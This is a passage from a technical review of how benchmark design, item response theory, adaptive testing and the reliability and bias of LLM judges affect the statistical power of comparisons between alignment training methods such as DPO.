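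$$SE(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}$$

For instance, 400 prompts with *a* = 1 and perfectly matched difficulty have a total information of 100, so the standard error is 0.1.

Suppose two models differ by 0.2 on the ability scale. On a prompt with *a* = 1 that both pass about half the time, their pass rates differ by 5 percentage points. For 80% power, the ability difference must be 2.8 standard errors, so its standard error must be 0.071. Each model's own standard error must then be about 0.05, which requires test information of roughly 392. Dividing 392 by the information in one prompt gives the number of prompts needed.

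| Discrimination | Difficulty | Pass rate | Gap between the models (points) | Information per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched | 50% | 5.0 | 0.25 | 1,570 |
| 2 | Matched | 50% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 390 |
| 1 | 2 units too easy | 88% | 2.1 | 0.105 | 3,740 |
| 2 | 2 units too easy | 98% | 0.7 | 0.071 | 5,550 |

(Prompts that are two units too hard give the same numbers, with pass rates of 12% and 2%.)

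Doubling the prompts' discrimination, *a*, cuts the test to a quarter of its length if their difficulty matches the models' ability, but lengthens it if the difficulty is too far off. A prompt with high discrimination separates models only in a narrow range of ability, and outside it nearly all models pass or nearly all fail. When difficulty and ability differ by more than about 1.7 units, prompts with *a* = 1 are more informative than prompts with *a* = 2.

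When all the prompts are alike, a plain comparison of pass rates needs exactly the numbers in the table, so the table doesn't depend on any special way of scoring. Item response theory adds no power of its own here, but it identifies the prompts that provide power.

Guessing reduces the information each prompt provides. On a four-option question, where guessing sets a floor of 25%, a prompt of matched difficulty provides 60% as much information as it would without guessing, so the evaluation needs about 650 prompts instead of 390. With two options, a prompt provides only a third as much.

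A mismatch of two units is realistic. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions in total. Their method, PSN-IRT, fits a four-parameter IRT model by training one neural network to estimate the language models' abilities and another to estimate the properties of the questions. The difficulty of the hardest questions rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.

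They then tried to find smaller sets of questions that would rank the models as people do in public voting arenas. Among the strong models, the ranking from all 41,871 questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.24 with the arena ranking. For the 1,000 questions with the most information, the correlation was 0.90. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs. If so, the full set ordered 13 pairs the same way as the arena, and the selected questions ordered 20 the same way.

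Choosing the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination, regardless of difficulty, reached only 0.38, and the strong models' scores on them hardly varied. These questions separated strong models from weak ones so well that they were useless for comparing strong models with each other. This is a real-data example of the last row of the table. The 0.90 is also somewhat suspect, because it rests on only seven models and the method estimates four properties of each question from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers.

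More discriminating prompts don't reduce the relative effect of variation between training runs. A prompt that doubles the gap between two methods also doubles the gap between a lucky and an unlucky checkpoint of the same method, so only the noise from prompts, answers and verdicts shrinks relative to the gap between methods.

### Narrow or wide difficulty

The test in the second row of the table is a gamble on knowing the models' level. A more cautious design spreads the difficulties evenly from two units below the expected level to two units above it. For the same difference of 0.2, the designs compare as follows:

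| Test design | Prompts needed if the models are at the expected level | Prompts needed if they are 2 units away |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, *a* = 1 | 1,570 | 3,740 |
| Spread, *a* = 1 | 2,060 | 3,260 |
| Concentrated, *a* = 2 | 390 | 5,550 |
| Spread, *a* = 2 | 810 | 1,570 |

With sharp prompts, spreading out the difficulties doubles the length of the test if the guess about the models' level was right, and cuts it by more than two thirds if the guess was wrong. With blunter prompts, spreading them out makes little difference. So the difficulties should be close to the compared models' level when that level is known, and spread out when it isn't.

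Alignment researchers have an advantage here because the methods they compare usually start from the same model. They can run that starting checkpoint on a large pool of prompts, sample perhaps ten answers to each, and discard the prompts it always passes or always fails. Ten answers determine a pass rate only to within about 16 points, but that is enough to filter out the extremes.

Training can change a model's ability a lot, so the pool should lean toward prompts that are a little too hard for the starting checkpoint, with some spread in difficulty. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 6.8% to 19.2%, which is about 1.2 units on the ability scale if *a* = 1. A pass rate near 50% doesn't prove that a prompt discriminates between models. If every model guesses on a two-option question, the pass rate will be near 50%, but the question gives no information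 about ability. Finding out whether a prompt discriminates requires comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models.

Matching difficulty alone would halve the number of questions needed in the idealized case that fits Wang's measurements of benchmark noise. In that case, the average of $P(1-P)$ at 50% accuracy is 1/8, while equally discriminating questions at the right difficulty would reach the maximum of 1/4. Larger gains have to come from questions with higher discrimination.

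### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test doesn't need to know the level in advance. It estimates the model's ability as it goes and chooses each question accordingly. ATLAS, the system that Li and colleagues built, works like this:

1. It sets the ability estimate to 0 and asks the question whose difficulty is closest to that.
2. It grades the answer and updates the estimate, combining all the answers so far with a prior assumption about how abilities vary.
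3. It adds up the information of the questions asked so far at the new estimate and takes the inverse square root, which is the standard error.
4. It stops if the standard error is below a preset threshold and it has asked at least 30 questions. It also stops at 500 questions regardless.
5. Otherwise it calculates the information of every unused question at the current estimate, picks one at random from the top five, asks it, and goes back to step 2.

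The random choice in the last step keeps the test from using the same few questions for every model.

Li and colleagues calibrated the questions of five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. With the threshold at 0.1, the adaptive test needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole benchmark by an average of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for 100 randomly chosen questions. On TruthfulQA, the error was 0.064 with 48 adaptively chosen questions and 0.103 with 100 random ones.

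That is a large saving, but the HellaSwag errors are larger than they should be. An estimate with a standard error of 0.1 should be off by about 0.08 on average, and these were off by twice that. The WinoGrande error, 0.155, is also too large, but the TruthfulQA error isn't. One likely cause is that the procedure favors questions with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by chance. Whatever the cause, a power calculation based on the reported standard errors would overestimate power.

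The precision is also well below what is needed to compare training methods. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires a standard error of about 0.05 for each model. That is half the strictest threshold in these experiments, so it requires four times the information.

Calibrations also become less accurate as new models are released. When Li and colleagues calibrated the questions in the science benchmark ARC on models released before May 2024 and then tested later models, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

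Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive selection in a setting closer to a comparison of training methods. Their system, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the two-parameter model and always selects the question with the most information. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and then followed six other models through pretraining, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. Neighboring checkpoints differ very little, so a good test should produce a smooth curve of scores over training. The table gives the curve's total up-and-down movement relative to its net rise, averaged over models and benchmarks, where lower is better.

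| Questions | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions gave a curve about as smooth as 500 random ones. The middle column, where accuracy is converted to ability but the questions are still random, bears more directly on the dispute over how many prompts to use versus which ones. The conversion alone brought more than half of the improvement with 10 questions, but only about a quarter with 50 and none with 500. In all but the shortest tests, most of the gain in stability therefore came from the choice of questions.

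Hofmann and colleagues also found that the ability scale helped predict a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark from its estimate on another benchmark for the same skill. With 50 questions, the average distance between predicted and actual rank fell from 15.2 to 11.1 when they switched to ability estimates, and to 8.8 when they also selected the questions.

Adaptive selection also kept the tests sensitive for longer. Over the last 30% of one model's pretraining, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no clear trend, while the adaptive estimate kept rising. When the researchers set the test to stop at a fixed precision, it needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway. The researchers left post-trained models out of the calibration, so the same questions may not work as well on models after alignment training.

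When only two methods are being compared, a fully adaptive test has the drawback that the two models answer different questions, so the comparison is no longer paired. This would do no harm if the logistic model were exactly right, since the estimates already account for difficulty. In practice, some questions suit both models, or neither, for reasons the logistic model doesn't capture, and these effects cancel only if both models answer the same questions. A sensible compromise is to use the adaptive procedure to find the starting checkpoint's level, then test both models on one fixed set of prompts around that level.

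### Shorter benchmarks and more powerful ones

Much of the research on choosing questions aims to reproduce a full benchmark's score with fewer questions, which is a different goal from that of alignment papers. For *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) collected the answers of more than 5,000 models to six benchmarks and reduced the 28,632 questions to 858. They first took the best of many random draws of 350 questions from each benchmark and fitted logistic models to them. Then they divided the ability range into bands and kept the most informative question in each, so that the test would cover a wide range of ability.

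A model's answers to the 858 selected questions predicted its average score on the six full benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 points. The best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size had an error of 0.80 points. Selection therefore helped, though testing many random subsets and keeping the best achieved most of the same accuracy. On the math benchmark GSM8K alone, the selected questions did slightly worse than the best random subset.

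If the errors for two models are independent, an error of 0.58 points in each predicted score becomes an error of about 0.8 points in the difference between them, and the smallest gap that the short version could reliably reproduce is around 2.3 points. For the individual benchmarks, where the average error is 1.24 points, that gap is nearly 5 points. Even a short version that reproduced the full benchmark's scores perfectly would have no more power than the full benchmark, and alignment papers need more power.

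*MetaEval*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, has a similar aim. It treats a language model as either knowing or not knowing the answer to a question, and defines discrimination as how much more plausible the right answer is to a model that knows it. In the best case, 2.5% of MMLU-Pro's questions were enough to estimate the full score to within 1.2% on average.

Some evidence suggests that the logistic models can make rankings more reliable as well as save money. Li and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark into random halves and ranked the models on both. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 with plain accuracy and 0.981 with ability estimates. By the standard formula for test length, raising the correlation that much would otherwise take about three times as many questions. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to having 1.4 to 2.4 times as many.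 The gains came purely from weighting the answers differently. However, Li and colleagues ranked thousands of models of very different ability, and Hofmann and colleagues saw no such benefit when comparing neighboring checkpoints with 500 random questions.

All of these methods assume that one number describes a model's ability, which is questionable for alignment benchmarks. *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford student project by Ramprasath, compared ways of selecting questions from six benchmarks. On a 565-question version of MMLU, the 28 most informative questions reproduced the full ranking of 91 models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for random questions. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, selecting a fifth of the questions gave a correlation of only 0.63, and random selection did nearly as well at 0.58.

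BBQ tests for bias about age, gender, race and other things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) discusses a BBQ question about a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber. Answering it requires avoiding a stereotype about age and keeping track of who is who. A prompt like this measures at least two abilities, so ranking prompts by how well they fit a single scale may discard the ones that test the intended quality.

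The MMLU result is probably too optimistic. Ramprasath selected the questions using the same models whose ranking the questions then had to reproduce, and a few questions had estimated discriminations above 100. At values that high, the fitted curve rises almost vertically from failure to success, which can easily happen by chance with 91 models.

Researchers have also applied item response theory to safety benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues estimate that running a full modern suite takes on the order of 100,000 responses, most of which add little to the ranking. The UK AI Security Institute's study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models.

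### Ratings and pairwise verdicts

The logistic models above need answers that are right or wrong. That suits IFEval, but not MT-Bench's ratings or Arena-Hard's pairwise verdicts.

For ratings, the usual extension is the graded response model. It gives each prompt a discrimination and a series of thresholds $b_1<b_2<\dots$, one for each step up the scale. The probability that an answer gets at least rating *k* is

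$$P(X\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

and the probability of exactly *k* is the difference between two neighboring values. A pass-or-fail prompt is the special case with a single threshold.

A finer rating scale helps only modestly when a prompt's difficulty is well matched to the models. With infinitely many thresholds, the information in one rating approaches $a^2/3$, a third more than the $a^2/4$ from a perfectly matched pass-or-fail prompt. In the example with *a* = 1, this would reduce the number of prompts needed from 1,570 to about 1,180. The benefit is larger when the difficulty is two units off, because ratings would still need about 1,180 prompts while pass-or-fail prompts would need 3,740. Ratings therefore protect against misjudging the difficulty, as long as the judge spreads its ratings across the scale. If nearly every answer gets an 8 or a 9, the scale in effect has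 one threshold, like a pass-or-fail prompt.

For pairwise verdicts, the natural model is a Bradley–Terry formula with a separate discrimination for each prompt *i*:

$$P(\text{A beats B on prompt }i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Difficulty drops out because both models face the same prompt. When the models are nearly equal, the win probability is close to one half, and each verdict contributes about $a_i^2/4$ of information about the difference between them. With a difference of 0.2, prompts with *a* = 1 produce a 55% win rate and require 785 verdicts, while prompts with *a* = 2 produce a 60% win rate and require 196. These counts match those for five-point and ten-point margins.

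Difficulty still matters. If a request is so simple that both models answer it perfectly, the judge can't prefer the better model, and the discrimination is near zero for that pair. The same request may separate two weaker models very well. A researcher who estimates $a_i$ from old models should therefore use ones not too far below the current level. The researcher also can't estimate $a_i$ from the pair under comparison, because when every verdict is nearly a coin flip, it would take thousands of verdicts on the *same* prompt to tell a discrimination of 1 from 2.

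Arena-Hard selected its prompts without item response theory. According to Kipnis and colleagues, language models rated candidate prompts on seven criteria, and the 500 that looked best were kept. This method works for prompts that no model has answered yet, but it relies on the raters' idea of a good prompt, whereas item response theory uses evidence of which prompts separated models.

In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an item response model to shorten more than 100 benchmarks, including the alignment benchmarks IFEval and Arena-Hard. They ran only six models on each benchmark and created artificial models by letting subsets of the six vote on every prompt. They then fitted a logistic model with several abilities instead of one, grouped prompts with similar parameters, and kept one prompt from each group.

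A version of Arena-Hard with 250 of the 500 prompts reproduced the full score with an average error of 0.5 points, while a random half would typically miss by 1.4 to 1.8 points for a model scoring between 20% and 50%. With 123 prompts the error was 1.1 points. IFEval shrank from 541 prompts to 260 with an error of 1.1 points. Unlike metabench, the method doesn't require thousands of models. But it picks prompts that represent the whole benchmark, including the parts where two similar models tie, rather than prompts that would widen ORPO's 1.9-point lead over DPO.

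### Calibrating new prompts

ATLAS and metabench took their tables of earlier answers from a public leaderboard with thousands of models. A new alignment benchmark has nothing comparable, so someone must pay to collect the answers. Repeatedly asking the same few models makes each pass rate more accurate, but it does little for the estimate of a prompt's discrimination, which depends mainly on how many different models have answered the prompt.

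Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, get more information from each model by using fractional responses. Some models output a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. Ordinary grading would give full marks both to a model that gives the right option 90% and to one that gives it 55%, although the first is clearly more confident in the right answer. The method puts these probabilities and ordinary right-or-wrong answers into the same two-parameter item response model.

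The fitting works because the formula for the log-likelihood uses only the number of attempts and successes on each prompt, and it still works when the number of successes isn't whole. Seven passes in ten sampled answers are entered as 7 out of 10, and a reported probability of 0.9 is entered as 0.9 out of 1. In simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates of prompt parameters more than adding the same number of models with right-or-wrong answers. However, adding noisy right-or-wrong answers to an already precise set of probabilities sometimes increased the error, because the method weighted every observation equally.

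The repeated answers that alignment researchers sample to reduce generation noise could enter the item response model in the same way. Reported probabilities are less useful to them, because a language model that reasons before answering, or writes a page of advice, has no single probability of being right. Takayama and Shimizu also found systematic shifts in ability between two leaderboards that ran the same benchmark under different procedures, so answers from different sources may not belong on one scale without an adjustment.

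Predicting a prompt's parameters from its text would take even less work. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tried this on 11 sets of questions. They turned the text into a numerical representation and trained an item response model with several abilities on 80% of each set. It predicted the results on the remaining 20% well. When they trained it on one set and applied it to another, it could still often rank the language models on a given question. But its ranking of the questions by difficulty for a given model, which is what a benchmark designer needs, was much closer to chance. Text-based prediction can therefore help extend an existing benchmark, but the designer of a new kind of benchmark will have to run some models on it first.

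### Mislabeled prompts

A prompt with a wrong answer key is worse than uninformative, because the better method scores lower on it. If a share *m* of the prompts reverse the gap between methods like this, the overall gap shrinks by a factor of $1-2m$, and the number of prompts needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2m)^2$. The test needs 23% more prompts if 5% of the keys are wrong, and 56% more if 10% are wrong.

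Information-based selection automatically avoids many of these prompts because their discrimination is low. Hofmann and colleagues checked their selections against a version of MMLU in which annotators had marked label errors. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

Land and Bikel looked for the errors deliberately. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, four of which test judges and reward models on preferences. They fitted the four-parameter model to each question twice. The first fit assumed that a sufficiently able model always agrees with the answer key, and the second assumed that it never does. If the second fit explained the answers better, they flagged the question.

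They flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were outright mislabeled. One flagged reference answer, about business etiquette in Japan, included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark, such as marking a response as better because it met a formal constraint. Others came from older datasets that nobody had rechecked.

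The 95% figure calls for caution because GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models. The method also flags labels when strong models disagree with the key, so a mistake that strong models share would count as a success. A simpler rule, counting how many of the ten most able models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure. A benchmark designer could get most of the benefit from this rule without fitting a four-parameter model.

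Either check should use models other than the two being compared and happen before anyone knows which prompts each method won. Otherwise a researcher could remove the prompts that a favored method lost, and each removal would look like quality control.

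## The case for better judges

Adding prompts and choosing them well don't make the judge more accurate. A preference benchmark can only measure what people like as well as its judge can, and when two methods are close, a modest flaw in the judge can outweigh the difference between them. This may have happened when Qu and colleagues switched to a new judge and the Arena-Hard ranking changed.

One reason to fix the judge first is that random mistakes make every prompt less informative, so a poor judge can reduce power by more than a larger benchmark would increase it. Biased mistakes are worse because they can make the worse method score higher.

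### What random error costs

Suppose people would prefer method B's answer to DPO's on a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the prompts, and the judge reverses the true preference with probability $e$, no matter which method wrote the better answer. B then wins the prompts where its answer is better and the judge is right, plus those where its answer is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)(1-e)+\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)e=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\,\delta$$

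The margin shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, so the number of prompts needed grows by $1/(1-2e)^2$, as it does with wrong answer keys. For a true margin of five points and 80% power, this gives:

| Judge's accuracy | Measured margin (points) | Increase in prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | none | 785 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.2 times | 970 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 1.6 times | 1,230 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 2.8 times | 2,180 |
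| 70% | 2.0 | 6.3 times | 4,900 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 11 times | 8,700 |

Replacing a judge that is right 65% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time increases statistical power as much as quadrupling the number of benchmark items.

The formula assumes that people prefer one of the two answers to each prompt, that errors on different prompts are independent, and that the error rate doesn't depend on how close the two answers are. Real judges probably make most of their mistakes on close calls. Two checkpoints trained from the same base produce many close calls, so accuracy measured on pairs of very different models likely overstates how accurately a judge can compare them.

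The most fragile assumption is that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a more general formula for pass-or-fail verdicts, which carries over to preferences:

$$\text{measured win rate}=F+(T-F)\times\text{true win rate}$$

Here $T$ is the share of B's deserved wins that the judge awards to B, and $F$ is the share of DPO's deserved wins that the judge wrongly awards to B. If the judge errs at the same rate $e$ in both directions, $T-F$ equals $1-2e$, which gives the earlier result. If the two error rates differ, the measured win rate can be on the wrong side of 50%.

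### Noise, quirks and bias

Judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. One might change its verdict when shown the same comparison again. Another might get a particular comparison wrong every time, for instance because it has a fact about the prompt's subject wrong. A third might favor one training method's answers for their style, for instance because they are longer, have more bullet points or resemble the judge's own writing.

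| Kind of error | More calls to the same judge | More prompts | A panel of different judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change on repetition | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduces it |
| Stable quirks on particular prompts | No effect | Reduce it | Reduces it if the quirks differ |
| Bias toward one method's style | No effect | No effect | Reduces only the part the judges don't share |

If an 80% accurate judge made independent mistakes on each call, the majority of three calls would be right 90% of the time. If it made the same mistakes on every call, the majority would still be right 80% of the time. Likewise, making the judge always give its most probable verdict stops its verdicts from changing between calls but doesn't make them more accurate.

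*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated random variation from the effect of wording. The study gave 880 items to 25 judges, asking each question twice in one wording and twice in another. On all four types of task, changing the wording altered more verdicts than repeating the question did. Agreement fell most for ratings from 1 to 5, by roughly three times as much as for the next most sensitive task. A judge can therefore repeat a verdict reliably and still reverse it under an equivalent instruction. Spreading repeated calls over several wordings would average out some of the effect of wording.

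Language models and people also appear to find different things hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 models rate 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. They fitted a Rasch model that accounts for each summary's overall quality, each rater's strictness and the difficulty of scoring well on each quality, then compared the actual ratings with its predictions. The sizes of the gaps for language models and for human raters had a correlation of only 0.145. The models had more trouble with factual consistency, and people had more trouble with coherence.

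Because the models ran without random sampling, rerunning them would produce the same departures. Using more prompts averages these departures out if they favor each method equally often. But language model judges may be poor at detecting the improvement if a training method mainly improves factual consistency.

### A small bias in a large sample

Suppose DPO is slightly better than method B, which deserves to win on only 48% of prompts. The judge likes B's style a little. It recognizes B's better answers 84% of the time and DPO's better answers 76% of the time, so $T$ is 0.84, $F$ is 0.24, and B's measured win rate is

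$$0.24+0.60\times0.48=52.8\%$$

The judge is about 80% accurate, yet it ranks the worse method higher. The next table compares it with a judge that is also 80% accurate but errs equally in both directions.

| Prompts | Unbiased judge: chance of correctly finding DPO better | Biased judge: chance of wrongly finding B better |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7% | 20% |
| 805 | 10% | 36% |
| 1,600 | 16% | 61% |
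| 4,900 | 39% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 67% | more than 99% |

With 4,900 prompts, enough to detect this two-point margin with a perfect judge, the biased judge gives a statistically significant but wrong result almost every time. Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem, because telling 84% from 76% with 80% power takes about 780 human-labeled prompts, and a check on 100 prompts would just show an accuracy near 80%.

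Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows this happening with real data. Trained human raters scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores were about equal across topics (*p* = 0.47). Six language models from six providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their ratings. The averaged ratings differed between topics (*p* = 0.00019), mainly because the panel rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale. Agreement with the human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.66, which researchers call "substantial".

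High agreement between a judge and humans doesn't prevent false positives in an uncorrected comparison. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. A judge with less random noise but the same bias produces a clearer false difference, just as a larger sample does.

### Choosing the better answer or scoring each one

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much individual judges' tastes affect a comparison. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on prompts from three public benchmarks and a specially selected set. Anand then divided the variance in scores into components. One of them, $\sigma^2_{sj}$, measures how much particular judges favor particular systems beyond their general strictness and the systems' general quality. In a system's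 average score, its contribution to the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of judges. The number of prompts doesn't appear.

This limits reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj}}$$

where $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems. When six current judges scored answers from 0 to 5, this ceiling was 0.80 for MT-Bench's prompts, 0.83 for AlpacaEval 2's and 0.92 for Arena-Hard's. Including three other judges, one of them deliberately weak, lowered the ceilings to 0.60, 0.71 and 0.79.

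On matched MT-Bench prompts, replacing a generic scoring instruction with the benchmark's own template, ten-point scale and reference answers also raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80.

In a smaller experiment with 11 systems and four judges, asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling much further, to 0.986. The 95% interval, from 0.93 to 1, is above every ceiling for the 0-to-5 scores under the six current judges, except the ceiling for the specially selected set, which was also 0.93. This may be because judges who agree on which answer is better still disagree about how many points the difference is worth.

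The choice of judge matters even with a ceiling of 0.986, which is so high because the systems differed widely. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and their win rates against a common baseline ran from 10% to 87%, which makes $\sigma^2_s$ very large. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so a single judge's preferences typically move a system's win rate by about 3.3 points and the difference between two systems by about 4.7. Many of the gaps in alignment papers are smaller than that.

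Anand attributes the remaining imprecision of pairwise tests to small effects and a few hundred prompts, but the paper's own figures suggest the judge is the larger problem. Going from 500 prompts to 805 reduced the smallest significant difference only from 10.1 to 9.8 points, while adding a second judge at 805 prompts reduced it to 7.1. These estimates are rough because they come from few judges and systems. Two checkpoints trained from the same base may also have similar styles, in which case a judge's taste would affect the comparison less.

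When Anand averaged judges in groups of two or three, the system-by-judge variance fell almost exactly in proportion to the size of the group, as the formula predicts. But the judges have to be different models. Calling the same model through a second provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct models.

More judges don't necessarily bring the results closer to human opinion. On a set of summaries with expert ratings, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stopped improving before the panel reached nine judges.

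Pairwise judging also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct it, but showing the judge every pair in both orders does.

### Item response models of judges

Item response theory can describe judges as well as prompts. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply the graded response model by treating the answers under evaluation as the test takers and each wording of the judge's instructions as a test question. They tested seven judges on 20 criteria for text and images, using the original instructions and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms.

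They used two measures of judge quality. Prompt consistency measures how tightly a judge's ratings cluster for answers of similar estimated quality, and whether this changes with the prompt's wording. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No judge was acceptable by both measures on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o, for example, passed both on six.

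On a dialogue benchmark, replacing a three-point rating scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability to at least 0.90 for all seven judges on the three criteria tested. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. More detailed instructions mostly improved prompt consistency.

A biased judge can still do well on both measures. If it gives long answers a bonus under every wording, its ratings are consistent, and the model counts the bonus as part of the answers' quality. Choi and colleagues therefore also compare the judge's ratings with human ratings.

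For pairwise verdicts, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge $k$ a discrimination parameter $\gamma_k$:

$$P(\text{judge }k\text{ prefers }A\text{ to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' quality scores. This is the same as the earlier pairwise model, except that the discrimination $\gamma_k$ belongs to the judge instead of the prompt. When the two models are nearly equal in quality, the information in a verdict is therefore proportional to $\gamma_k^2$.

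In one pool of eight judges, the estimates ran from 0.05 to 3.5. By this measure, a verdict from the best judge, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, was worth about six from Qwen2.5-7B and about 60 from Mixtral 8x7B. Fitting the model gives the better judges more weight automatically.

Treating all judges as equal can also make the error bars wrong. In simulations, the equal-weight model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. On Chatbot Arena data, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996.

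Xu and colleagues also report that weighting narrowed the confidence intervals on this dataset by 5.4%. But the weighted scores were about a third closer together, so the intervals became wider relative to the differences between models.

The larger weakness is that the method learns which judges to trust from their verdicts, without human labels, and assumes that judges make independent errors. If most of the panel favors long answers, the method will treat a judge that ignores length as unreliable and give it less weight. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

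Comparing judges with people is a more direct check. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one label per item from a human panel with a language model's label and tests whether disagreement within the panel rises by more than 10%. Across 18 judges and 20 datasets, the replacement was acceptable in 35% of cases, or 47% with each judge's best prompting technique. About 100 items were often enough for this test. It is a reasonable way to reject a bad judge, but it doesn't test whether the errors of a judge that passes favor one training method.

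### Correcting for length

Alignment researchers correct judges for length bias more often than for any other bias. AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. AlpacaEval's developers reported that this correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

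The correction costs some power. If one model's answers are always longer by the same amount, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. In a simple linear version of the regression, the correction multiplies the variance of the win rate by about

$$1+\frac{\bar x^2}{s^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average length difference and $s$ is its standard deviation across prompts. When the average difference is as large as the standard deviation, the comparison needs twice as many prompts.

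The regression can also remove a real improvement. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the human annotators behind their preference data chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Some of those answers were presumably longer because they contained more useful information. The regression uses only the judge's verdicts, so it can't distinguish the value people place on a fuller answer from the judge's bias toward length.

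Including explicit length and format requirements in prompts can reduce the effect of answer length on scores. In Anand's data, length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, but length and score were almost uncorrelated on prompts with these requirements. Neither this approach nor AlpacaEval's regression addresses a judge's other biases. One of these, a judge's preference for its own answers, explained less than 5% of the system-by-judge variance in Anand's data.

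### Correcting with human labels

A random sample of human verdicts can correct a bias that nobody has identified. Feng and colleagues do this by estimating the judge's error rates. Their method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit:

1. People label a small set of answers, and the judge labels the same answers.
2. The researcher estimates how often the judge flags real failures and how often it wrongly flags good answers.
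3. These two rates convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate that the judge should report.
4. The judge labels a much larger set, and the model passes only if the reported rate is far enough below the converted limit to allow for uncertainty in both sets.

The last step matters because a small human sample gives only a rough estimate of the judge's errors. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test beats one that uses the human labels alone. For a win rate near 50% and the same error rate $e$ in both directions, the condition reduces to $(1-2e)^2>\tfrac12$, so the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. With an 80% accurate judge and 100 human labels, the corrected win rate would have a standard error of about 6.7 points even with unlimited judge verdicts, compared with 5 points from the human labels alone.

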